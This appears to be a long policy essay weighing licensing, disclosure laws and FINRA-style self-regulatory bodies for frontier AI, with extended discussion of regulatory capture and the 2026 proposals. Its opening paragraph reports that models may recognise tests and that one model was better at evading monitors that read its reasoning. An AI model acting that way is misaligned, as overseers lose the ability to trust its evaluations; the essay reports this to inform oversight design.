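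Models may also behave differently in tests. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell raised the concern that training might encourage advanced models to behave well under examination and worse afterward. By late 2026 developers had some evidence that models could recognize tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognize when it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves worse outside one, but it makes a good result less reassuring, and an agency could not fix the problem by repeating the same kind of test. Researchers could instead study the calculations inside the model, although in 2024 they had mostly done so with small models.

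To see how much this matters in the worked example, suppose the 1% chance of danger consists of 0.8% for hazards named in advance and 0.2% for unforeseen ones. Suppose also that the review catches 70% of the named hazards but only 20% of the unforeseen ones, which is still 60% overall, and that half of the safe models it wrongly holds back are stopped because of vague suspicion and the other half because of worries about a named hazard.

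The search for unforeseen hazards then prevents losses of 0.002 × 0.2 × $500 billion, or $0.2 billion, but causes delays that cost about the same, so it has almost no net benefit. The whole $2.6 billion comes from the named hazards, and a narrow license like the one Senator Romney's group proposed in 2024 would have secured it. If reviewers caught 40% of the unforeseen hazards, a general license would be worth about $0.2 billion more than a narrow one. It would also be worth more if unforeseen hazards tended to cause larger losses than named ones. The choice between the two licenses therefore depends largely on the share of unforeseen hazards that reviewers would catch, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

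The evidence so far suggests that a general licensing requirement mainly lets officials stop a model once something makes them suspicious. This is less valuable than being able to detect unknown dangers, but it could still be worth having.

### What officials can do without knowing the hazard

Supporters reply that a license puts the burden of proof on developers, so an odd result they can't explain counts against them. *Certified Safe* suggests that developers set out their evidence as a tree. At the top is the claim that a model meets a requirement, with narrower claims below it and test results at the bottom. Officials could then see which claims lacked support.

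The threat of refusal also affects how much a company tests. According to Carpenter and Ezell, companies test more when a regulator demands stronger evidence than they would have required of themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Salvador expects the same of AI developers, because their models fall behind the frontier within a year or so. The developer may still fail to think of the right danger. It will normally argue that a model is safe by working through a list of threats, as the agency would, so shifting the burden of proof may only change who writes the incomplete list, although the company does know the model better.

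Officials could also attach conditions when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes a category for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain quite uncertain. Its example is an assistant that can read and summarize large amounts of biology research as well as a person can, but cannot produce new insights. The developer would keep the weights away from high-risk groups and watch for new techniques that made the model more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared in, say, 12 months, the restrictions could end. Officials would not need to guess the hazard in advance, but the company would lose some customers over a danger that might not exist.

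Staged release is the best answer to Amodei's point about the million users. A developer could release a model to a small group and then to larger ones, so that users discovered its surprises while there was still time to withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a short risk assessment about every three months after release, and avoiding large jumps in capability. A regulator might, for example, let a new model use at most three times the computing power of the largest model already known to be safe (the figure is invented). This should make surprises smaller, but it would slow every frontier developer, including those whose next model was harmless.

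If a danger appears after release, the agency could revoke its approval. Revocation works only while the developer controls the model, so Anderljung and colleagues advise against publishing weights until release looks sufficiently safe. It also requires someone to keep looking for dangers, which companies often neglect to do even in the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A frontier model may be obsolete in much less than five years.

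Congress could require staged release and repeated testing, and let an agency halt a release, without creating a license. A license would also make waiting the default when officials are uncertain, which is especially valuable before the release of an open-weight model.

The default matters most if regulators might not get a chance to act after the first disaster. Regulators have usually learned from experience, including bad experience, and Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop the same way. But they add that the most severe risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, so learning from a disaster could come too late. They also caution that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, because people would respond to the danger in other ways.

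## The case that a license would protect the largest companies

Getting a license takes time and money. Critics argue that this requirement would hurt the largest companies least and might even help them. Once OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held licenses, a newcomer would need an agency's approval before it could compete with them, and the agency might have learned what counts as safe from those companies. Economists were making the same argument about licensing truckers and barbers half a century before anyone applied it to AI.

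### Why a company might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. If a government gave an industry cash, new companies would enter to collect a share, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. A license does this well because working without one is a crime. When Stigler wrote, the federal government was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new trucking certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades while freight grew.

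Voters put up with this because few notice it. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will pay for lobbyists and campaign donations, while a customer who loses a few dollars has no reason to find out about it. Stigler tested the theory on state licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations. The results tended to support it, but he called them "not robust." He also found that licensed occupations worked less often than unlicensed ones for businesses, which have a reason to fight a rule that raises their costs. Frontier developers sell to banks, software makers and other large companies, so by Stigler's logic they should find it harder than barbers did to get a license that raises prices.

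Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes who supports such rules. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle expected companies to oppose costly regulations, but he met industry representatives who feared he might get rid of some. He compared them to bootleggers, who like laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they can sell more illegal alcohol. Baptists lobby openly for the same laws on moral grounds. In the AI debate, developers who want fewer rivals are in the bootleggers' position, and people who fear a catastrophe are in the Baptists', whether or not their fears are justified. One company can easily employ both kinds of people.

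A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. Predatory pricing is expensive and may never pay off, but raising rivals' costs can pay off immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because the rivals produce less and the price goes up.

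Their model has one dominant company and a group of small ones that accept the market price. The dominant company gains from a rule if

*m* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*)) > *a*

Here *m* is the amount the rule adds to the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, *a* is the amount it adds to the dominant company's average cost, and *s* is the dominant company's market share. The other two terms measure how strongly customers cut back (*e*) and small companies expand (*f*) when the price rises. The left side is the price increase if the dominant company keeps its output the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 70%, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2. A rule that costs the small companies $1 a unit then raises the price by about 38 cents, so the dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than that per unit.

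The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs deals with costs that grow with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. It fits a license only roughly, because much of the cost of a license would be the same whether a developer had a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost gives a small company no reason to produce less as long as it stays in business, but it may drive the company out or stop it from entering.

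### Rules too strict for newcomers or too weak for incumbents

People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

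Capture can work in two opposite directions. Stigler worried about rules that keep newcomers out. Companies can also get an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, suggests that corrosive capture is now considerably more common. It is probably easier to organize, since every company likes lower costs, while a barrier to entry usually hurts some companies in the industry.

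An AI agency could make both mistakes. It might require three years of incident records from every applicant, which no new company would have. It might also accept Google's own safety tests without repeating any of them. Both decisions would help Google, but the first is too strict and the second is too lax, so they need different remedies. Making the license lighter to avoid capture may make the corrosive kind worse.

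Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) compares AI licensing with broadcast licensing. Its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In his account, the licenses shut out competitors and enriched their holders, while the duties that came with broadcast licenses, such as fairness and a diversity of voices, were gradually weakened at the industry's request. The comparison has a weakness, which Wheeler partly acknowledges. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away. AI models don't interfere with each other this way, and none of the main AI licensing proposals caps the number of licenses.

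Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be without the regulation, from strong capture, which does not. In the previous section's example, reviewing a model before release gained the public $2.6 billion on average. If incumbents influenced the license terms so that reduced competition cost the public $1 billion per model, the capture would be weak and the license would still be worth having. If the cost were $3 billion, the public would be better off with no license. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, critics of an AI license have to show that capture would be strong as well as likely.

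A license could entrench incumbents through the cost of compliance, their influence over the standards, and the licensing agency's dependence on them for expertise and staff.

### The cost of compliance

Suppose a license costs every holder $50 million a year: $20 million for security, $15 million for tests, $10 million for lawyers and compliance staff, and $5 million for outside audits. Calloway is a large developer and Pellow a small one. Both companies and all the numbers are invented.

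| | Calloway | Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Annual cost of compliance | $50 million | $50 million |
| Share of budget if everyone needs a license | 0.25% | 25% |
| Share of budget if only companies with budgets of $1 billion or more need one | 0.25% | 0% |

Without a threshold, Pellow's burden is 100 times as heavy as Calloway's, even if nobody intends that. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even rules that do more good than harm can reduce competition, because large companies handle the costs more easily.

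The threshold removes Pellow's burden. It also caps the burden on other companies at 5% of their budgets, which is what a company with a budget of exactly $1 billion would pay. The maximum share is the cost of compliance divided by the threshold, so to lower it to 1% Congress would have to exempt every company with a budget below $5 billion. The exemption is a good reply to the claim that a license would crush small companies. It also has some support from Stigler, who observed that small companies have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received only 3.8%.

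The 5% limit does not cover delay, however. If a company with a $1 billion budget waited three months for approval, it might spend $250 million on salaries and computing before its new model earned anything. Calloway would have to wait too, but it could keep selling last year's model to its millions of customers.

A threshold also gives the least help to the companies that matter most to competition at the frontier. Pellow does not threaten Calloway while its budget is $200 million. A company that could take Calloway's customers would probably have to grow past $1 billion first, and it would then face its first inspection and wait for approval just as it was trying to catch up. It might decide to stay below the threshold or sell itself to Calloway. Investors who expected this might put less money into it from the start. Congress could phase the requirements in gradually, which would ease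 the cost of compliance but do little about the wait.

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Suppose that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and that the price of computing halves every two years (both figures are invented). After four years the same training run costs $25 million, and the $50 million cost of compliance has risen from half the cost of training to double it. The agency could raise the threshold, but more efficient training methods could require it to lower the threshold instead, as Altman told the Senate in 2023. A threshold based on spending or revenue would avoid part of this problem, though a later Congress could lower that as well.

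Open-weight models are the hardest case for a threshold. A developer that gives its model away has less revenue to pay for compliance and may be unable to meet some conditions however much it spends. Ball notes that such developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A license that required monitoring would in effect ban open release above the threshold.

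That ban would also affect companies below the threshold. The Brookings article describes a large group of small developers who rely on free models. If Pellow had built its products on one of these models and the agency refused to approve the next version, Pellow might have to buy access from Calloway, even though Pellow never needed a license. Supporters can answer that some models are too dangerous to publish, and they may be right, but blocking those models would still leave small companies more dependent on large ones.

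Frontier models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most startups could not reach the frontier even if compliance were free. An extra $50 million a year for compliance looks like a modest barrier next to the price of chips, but a slow review could be a much bigger one.

### Influence over the standards

Suppose Congress tells a new agency to license models that are "safe and secure." The agency has no tests for these qualities at first, so it asks developers how they check their models. Calloway, a large developer, sends a team of engineers and a 300-page manual. Pellow, a small one, sends nobody because its engineers are busy. The agency adopts most of the manual. Calloway can then comply by carrying on as before, while a newcomer with a different design has to copy Calloway's methods or persuade officials that its own are equally good.

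Using regulation to disadvantage rivals is a very old tactic. Yandle describes how London's weavers obtained a provision in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. They presumably didn't have to change their own looms. Salop and Scheffman make the same point about modern product standards, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

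Officials could go along with this without being corrupt. Yandle thought regulators preferred simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. An agency that had to evaluate five approaches to safety would need more staff than one that told everyone to follow Calloway's manual.

Calloway's influence could also make the standards too weak. Its manual would probably leave out any test that its own models tend to fail. The agency might then be strict only about what Calloway does well, so newcomers would face a barrier and the public would get less protection than it expected.

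Offers of help like Microsoft's in 2023 should make people suspicious, but an agency that turned them all down would probably write worse tests. The large companies also want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they don't release, whereas Meta, when Wheeler wrote in 2024, had built its strategy around giving its models away. A standard that suited OpenAI could have shut out Meta, so the incumbents might have trouble agreeing on what to ask for. If they disagreed, officials would get a second expert opinion, though probably not from a company as small as Pellow.

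### Dependence on the companies for expertise and staff

Even with good tests, somebody has to decide whether a strange result is dangerous, and the developers employ many of the people best qualified to decide. An agency would get most of its information about a model from the company that made it and recruit some of its examiners from the same few companies. Some of those examiners would hope to go back to better-paid jobs there.

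Ball argues that regulators in complicated technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate, even when everyone is honest. A lack of funding could make this worse. By his account, Congress underfunded the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though the controls had support from both parties. An underfunded AI agency would have to rely even more on what companies told it. But Ball acknowledges that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people.

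Officials might also come to see the world as the industry does, without noticing the change. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture.

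The evidence on whether people who move between agencies and industry weaken regulation is mixed. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) describe research as inconclusive on whether such moves have made the Securities and Exchange Commission less vigorous. Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business issued more regulation, enforced it more strictly and were associated with more complex rules, though this doesn't show that their careers caused the difference. If they did, an AI agency full of former OpenAI staff might be tougher than critics expect and still favor large companies, which can better afford the lawyers needed to handle complex rules.

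A decision that pleases the industry may still be the best one available. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who shows that regulators may have to favor companies to some extent in order to get information from them. The public can still do better this way than with a ban or no regulation at all.

Dependence must also affect companies unequally to entrench any of them. An examiner who has already reviewed five of Calloway's models will know what to expect from the sixth, while a newcomer's first model might take months longer. If newcomers regularly waited longer than incumbents, the license would protect the incumbents even if every examiner tried to be fair.

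### Fewer developers with shared weaknesses

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this kind of concentration would make AI more dangerous. Their essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats licensing as a form of non-proliferation, like efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If only a handful of companies could build the best models, thousands of apps would depend on each one, and an attacker who found a flaw in a model could exploit it in all of those apps. A job applicant might be turned down by every employer in a field because they all used the same model to read résumés. A few developers would also have great influence over what people could say to a chatbot and what opinions they heard from it.

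Kapoor and Narayanan include regulatory capture in their list of risks. If companies won a licensing regime, they could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofit groups build and examine the best models, since experience in computer security suggests that people find flaws faster in the open.

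They also object that a license would not work, because criminals would ignore it and training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition model to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train. They think a license for only the most powerful models would help for a few years at most.

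These two complaints can both be true if honest companies obey a licensing law that criminals ignore. The public would then get less competition without much more safety. If honest companies ignored the law too, the license would not keep anyone out of the market. Even if they obeyed it, falling costs would shorten the incumbents' advantage unless the threshold fell too.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about shared weaknesses is more original, but it is hard to say how much a license would add to the problem. They report that thousands of apps already depended on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without a license requirement. A few models that an agency had examined carefully might also have fewer flaws in total than many that nobody had examined. Whether the public ended up safer would depend on how good the examinations were.

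### A chokepoint for other industries

Ball worries more about other groups lobbying the agency than about AI companies doing so. AI threatens the incomes of groups such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, which together are among the most powerful in American politics. If one agency had authority over every frontier model, they would all know which agency to lobby. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice a model gave. Each request could sound like a safety measure, but together they could make AI slower to improve and less useful.

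Railroads did something like this to trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. According to Stigler, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Road damage can hardly have been the reason for the difference, since serving a second station doesn't make a truck harder on the road.

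Ball concedes that interest groups would lobby under any system of regulation. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would give legislators an easy way to avoid doing so. This is a better argument against a general license than against a narrow one, because the power to act on unforeseen hazards, which is the main attraction of a general license, would also give interest groups a reason to lobby. Officials who could consider any harm would have to listen when lawyers complained about bad legal advice from AI. Under a license limited to a few named hazards, like the one Senator Romney's group proposed, the lawyers would have to go back to Congress.

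This kind of pressure would hurt OpenAI as well as its rivals. It would protect incumbent law firms and hospitals, and might well leave a large AI developer worse off.

### Motive and effect

Much of the public argument has been about motives. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to describe the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team, accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was more concerned with effects and argued that strict controls would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to use the best models.

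The accusation returned in 2026 from several political directions. Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, and OpenAI called for international technical standards nine days later (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On the right, Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) compared such efforts to the airlines' hold over their old regulator. On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supported regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the big AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse." Even Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*,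 2026).

Incumbents have asked for a license, but this is weak evidence that they want to shut out rivals. A company might also ask for one because it believed its next model could help someone start an epidemic. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would give detectives good reason to question the son but would not be enough to convict him.

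The critics have self-interested motives too. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made his accusation, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups. Dismissing arguments for self-interest would exclude almost everyone in the debate. The companies also haven't sought barriers as consistently as the accusation suggests. Ball writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and by 2025 Altman wanted lighter rules. This could also be self-interest, but the kind that leads to weak rules rather than high barriers.

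Carpenter and Moss argue that proving capture requires a clear account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that shift. They think the airline regulator that Erickson cites comes closer to meeting this test than any other American case, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's role incomplete. A proposed AI license cannot meet the test, because there is no shift in policy to examine yet.

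The argument that a license would protect the largest companies doesn't depend on proof of regulatory capture. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace safety and environmental rules had fallen more heavily on small companies, and they called this predation. Carpenter and Moss reply that an unequal burden is not evidence that anyone planned it. They are right that "predation" is the wrong word, but a small company that can't afford to comply will close whether or not anyone planned the burden. Before passing a licensing law, Congress could estimate that burden by working out how much the next new developer would have to pay, how long it would have to wait and whose tests it would have to pass. Those estimates would be more useful than executives' statements that they want to be regulated.

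## The case for oversight without a license

Some critics of licensing agree that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, but they don't think developers should have to wait for an official's permission. They would rather make companies disclose more, follow safety rules and pay for breaking them, and several would let the government stop a model in an emergency. The weakest of these plans would change little about what the big developers already do, while the strongest would in effect require a license.

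### Disclosure laws and rules for whole companies

The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois are the lightest form of oversight without a license. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they choose their own safeguards and decide when to release a model. This adds little burden, since most frontier developers already had such frameworks, according to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Officials also don't have to decide which models are safe, which nobody knows how to do well yet.

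But a company can publish a weak plan and follow it faithfully. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, including Consumer Reports, told the Senate's leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to write the safety rules and independent auditors to check compliance. How well a disclosure law works also depends on what the state does with the reports it receives. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance worldwide.

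Rules can also apply to a company as a whole instead of to each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. The law would cover developers based on their total spending on AI research, because the computing power used to train a single model is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. Regulators would then look at the company's security, its testing and its use of its own unreleased models. Dunmore, the fictional developer from earlier sections, couldn't avoid the law by keeping each training run just below 10²⁶ operations. Like the financial test in Anthropic's plan, though, this rule wouldn't cover a startup that trained one powerful model cheaply.

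### Competing private certifiers

Ball's own framework, also from 2025, would have the government authorize private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models. Because several certifiers could compete, a developer with an unusual design could look for one that understood it, and interest groups would have no single agency to lobby.

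This bargain can work where the threat of lawsuits fails. In the example from the third section, Dunmore skipped a safety review because the review would have cost it $0.4 billion in delays on average and saved it only $0.3 billion in damages. Without the review, its expected damages were 1% × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. If a certifier required the same review and certification removed all of that liability, Dunmore would give up $0.4 billion to save $0.5 billion, so it would sign up.

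A second certifier, however, might offer a hasty review that cost only $0.1 billion in delays. Dunmore would save another $0.3 billion by using it, and the public would lose much of the benefit. To prevent this, the government would have to watch the certifiers closely. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, that might be as much work as watching the developers directly.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts instead with the government, which would have to check AI developers itself at first because no independent market for doing so exists yet. Private bodies could take over gradually, but only with the government's approval, and officials would always keep the authority to act.

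### A regulator without a veto

Tom Wheeler, whose Brookings article compared AI licenses with broadcast licenses, prefers a regulator that sets standards but issues no licenses. Companies would have to meet the standards but could start work without asking permission. The burden of proof would normally be on the regulator.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give a similar job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically measure how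 much AI was speeding up its own development.

If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that a weak CAISI would be no obstacle to release. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

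### How FINRA works

In the summer of 2026, much of the debate turned to self-regulatory organizations, industry-funded bodies that write and enforce their industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join FINRA, whose employees are not civil servants.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can cancel, add to or delete from its rules. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the rules of such a body bind its members with the force of law. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have material business ties to member firms. Congress has used similar arrangements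 for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of being too easy on brokers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has said that it favors the firms that fund it over ordinary investors, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

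SLCG earns money from securities litigation, so it isn't neutral, and one year is a short test. None of this evidence compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same work. Still, it fits Carpenter and Moss's view that industries now weaken their regulators more often than they use them to shut out rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that even a majority of public governors may not be enough, because their conflicts of interest can shift over time. It compares industry funding to the credit ratings that banks paid for before the 2008 financial crisis.

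### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Google calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A company would join once it had developed a frontier model, which at first could mean one trained with 10²⁶ operations. A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise the FARO, whose board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

Each company would first write its own safety plan. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the plan and applied appropriate testing standards. An outside auditor would check this once a year, using a standard set of documents. The company could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits of whether models met safety standards would begin after the FARO had adopted those standards.

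In its first stage, Google's plan is only a little stronger than a disclosure law. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed a bad plan perfectly, and the public would not see the auditor's report. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a bolder plan under his own name in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026. A standards body would use capability tests to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and could look for signs of deception.

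Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open-weight models. Startups and academics working below the frontier would be exempt. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so developers couldn't tailor their models to them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

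Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. More surprisingly, David Sacks also saw merit in it. Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has generally opposed anything that looks like a licensing regime, Kahn writes. Yet requiring a model to pass a test before release is model approval, a kind of license. The voluntary first stage probably made the plan easier to support. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. Hassabis gives a condition for the change but no date, and he doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were ready.

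Days later, news came out that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a draft plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, a larger part in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the draft, but President Trump had not seen it. It was unclear what tests a model would face, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do, so nobody could tell whether the plan amounted to a license.

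### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, has worked out many details that the other plans leave open. He doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would instead build a new supervisor around CAISI. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the FINRA-like organization. The supervisor would control that threshold, since incumbents would have an interest in setting it to favor themselves.

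Members' models, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations. The supervisor could ask the organization to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the organization working, because companies would rather draft their own rules. The organization would handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model. The supervisor would concentrate on major violations, for which it could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

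The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could gain much influence by paying a large share. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, 50 engineers would have used up the entire $50 million budget in Senator Romney's 2024 bill.

This is his best argument for a private body. He concedes that Congress could, in theory, give a government agency the same salaries, funding and speed. But he says Congress never has, though it has repeatedly given these advantages to self-regulatory organizations.

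### When a self-regulatory body becomes a licensing agency

Google's FARO would not issue licenses in its first stage, because a company would only have to attest that it had followed its own plan. The body Hassabis proposes would become a licensing agency once passing its tests became compulsory. Thomas's organization would be a licensing agency from the start. He would also bar foreign models from American cloud services until the organization certified them, and would let companies deploy foreign open-weight models only if the supervisor had registered them.

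FINRA already works partly this way. Brokerage firms have to belong to it, and it can expel them. It is a private body, but the SEC backs its decisions, so its private status probably matters little to a firm that has lost its membership.

It is less clear that the licensees would be in charge. On a board with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, the industry governors would need only two public votes for a majority if they voted together. They might often disagree, since a rule that is cheap for one developer to follow can be expensive for another. Thomas would also have members elect the industry governors, so that no company was guaranteed a seat for long. But under his plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He wants people the industry respects, but the rule would also let companies keep out their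 harshest critics.

Suppose Pellow, the small developer from the previous section, grows large enough to train a frontier model, and the organization's staff decide that the model has failed. Pellow's first appeal goes to the board, where an executive from Calloway, its largest rival, may have a vote. Pellow can then appeal to the supervisor and after that to a federal court, but by then Calloway may have released another model. A government agency might also be too friendly to Calloway, but Calloway would not have a vote there.

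Once passing the tests is compulsory, a self-regulatory organization has the main drawbacks of a licensing agency plus a conflict of interest, but it offers money and expertise that a government agency might never get. Congress could reduce the conflict by keeping industry governors out of decisions about individual models. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests separating the funding too, so that AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" means.

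### The federal bills of 2026

Three federal proposals from the second half of 2026 would let the government stop a model without requiring a license.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | When a model could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced July 2026 |
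| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Outline published November 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had drafted the Great American AI Act, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

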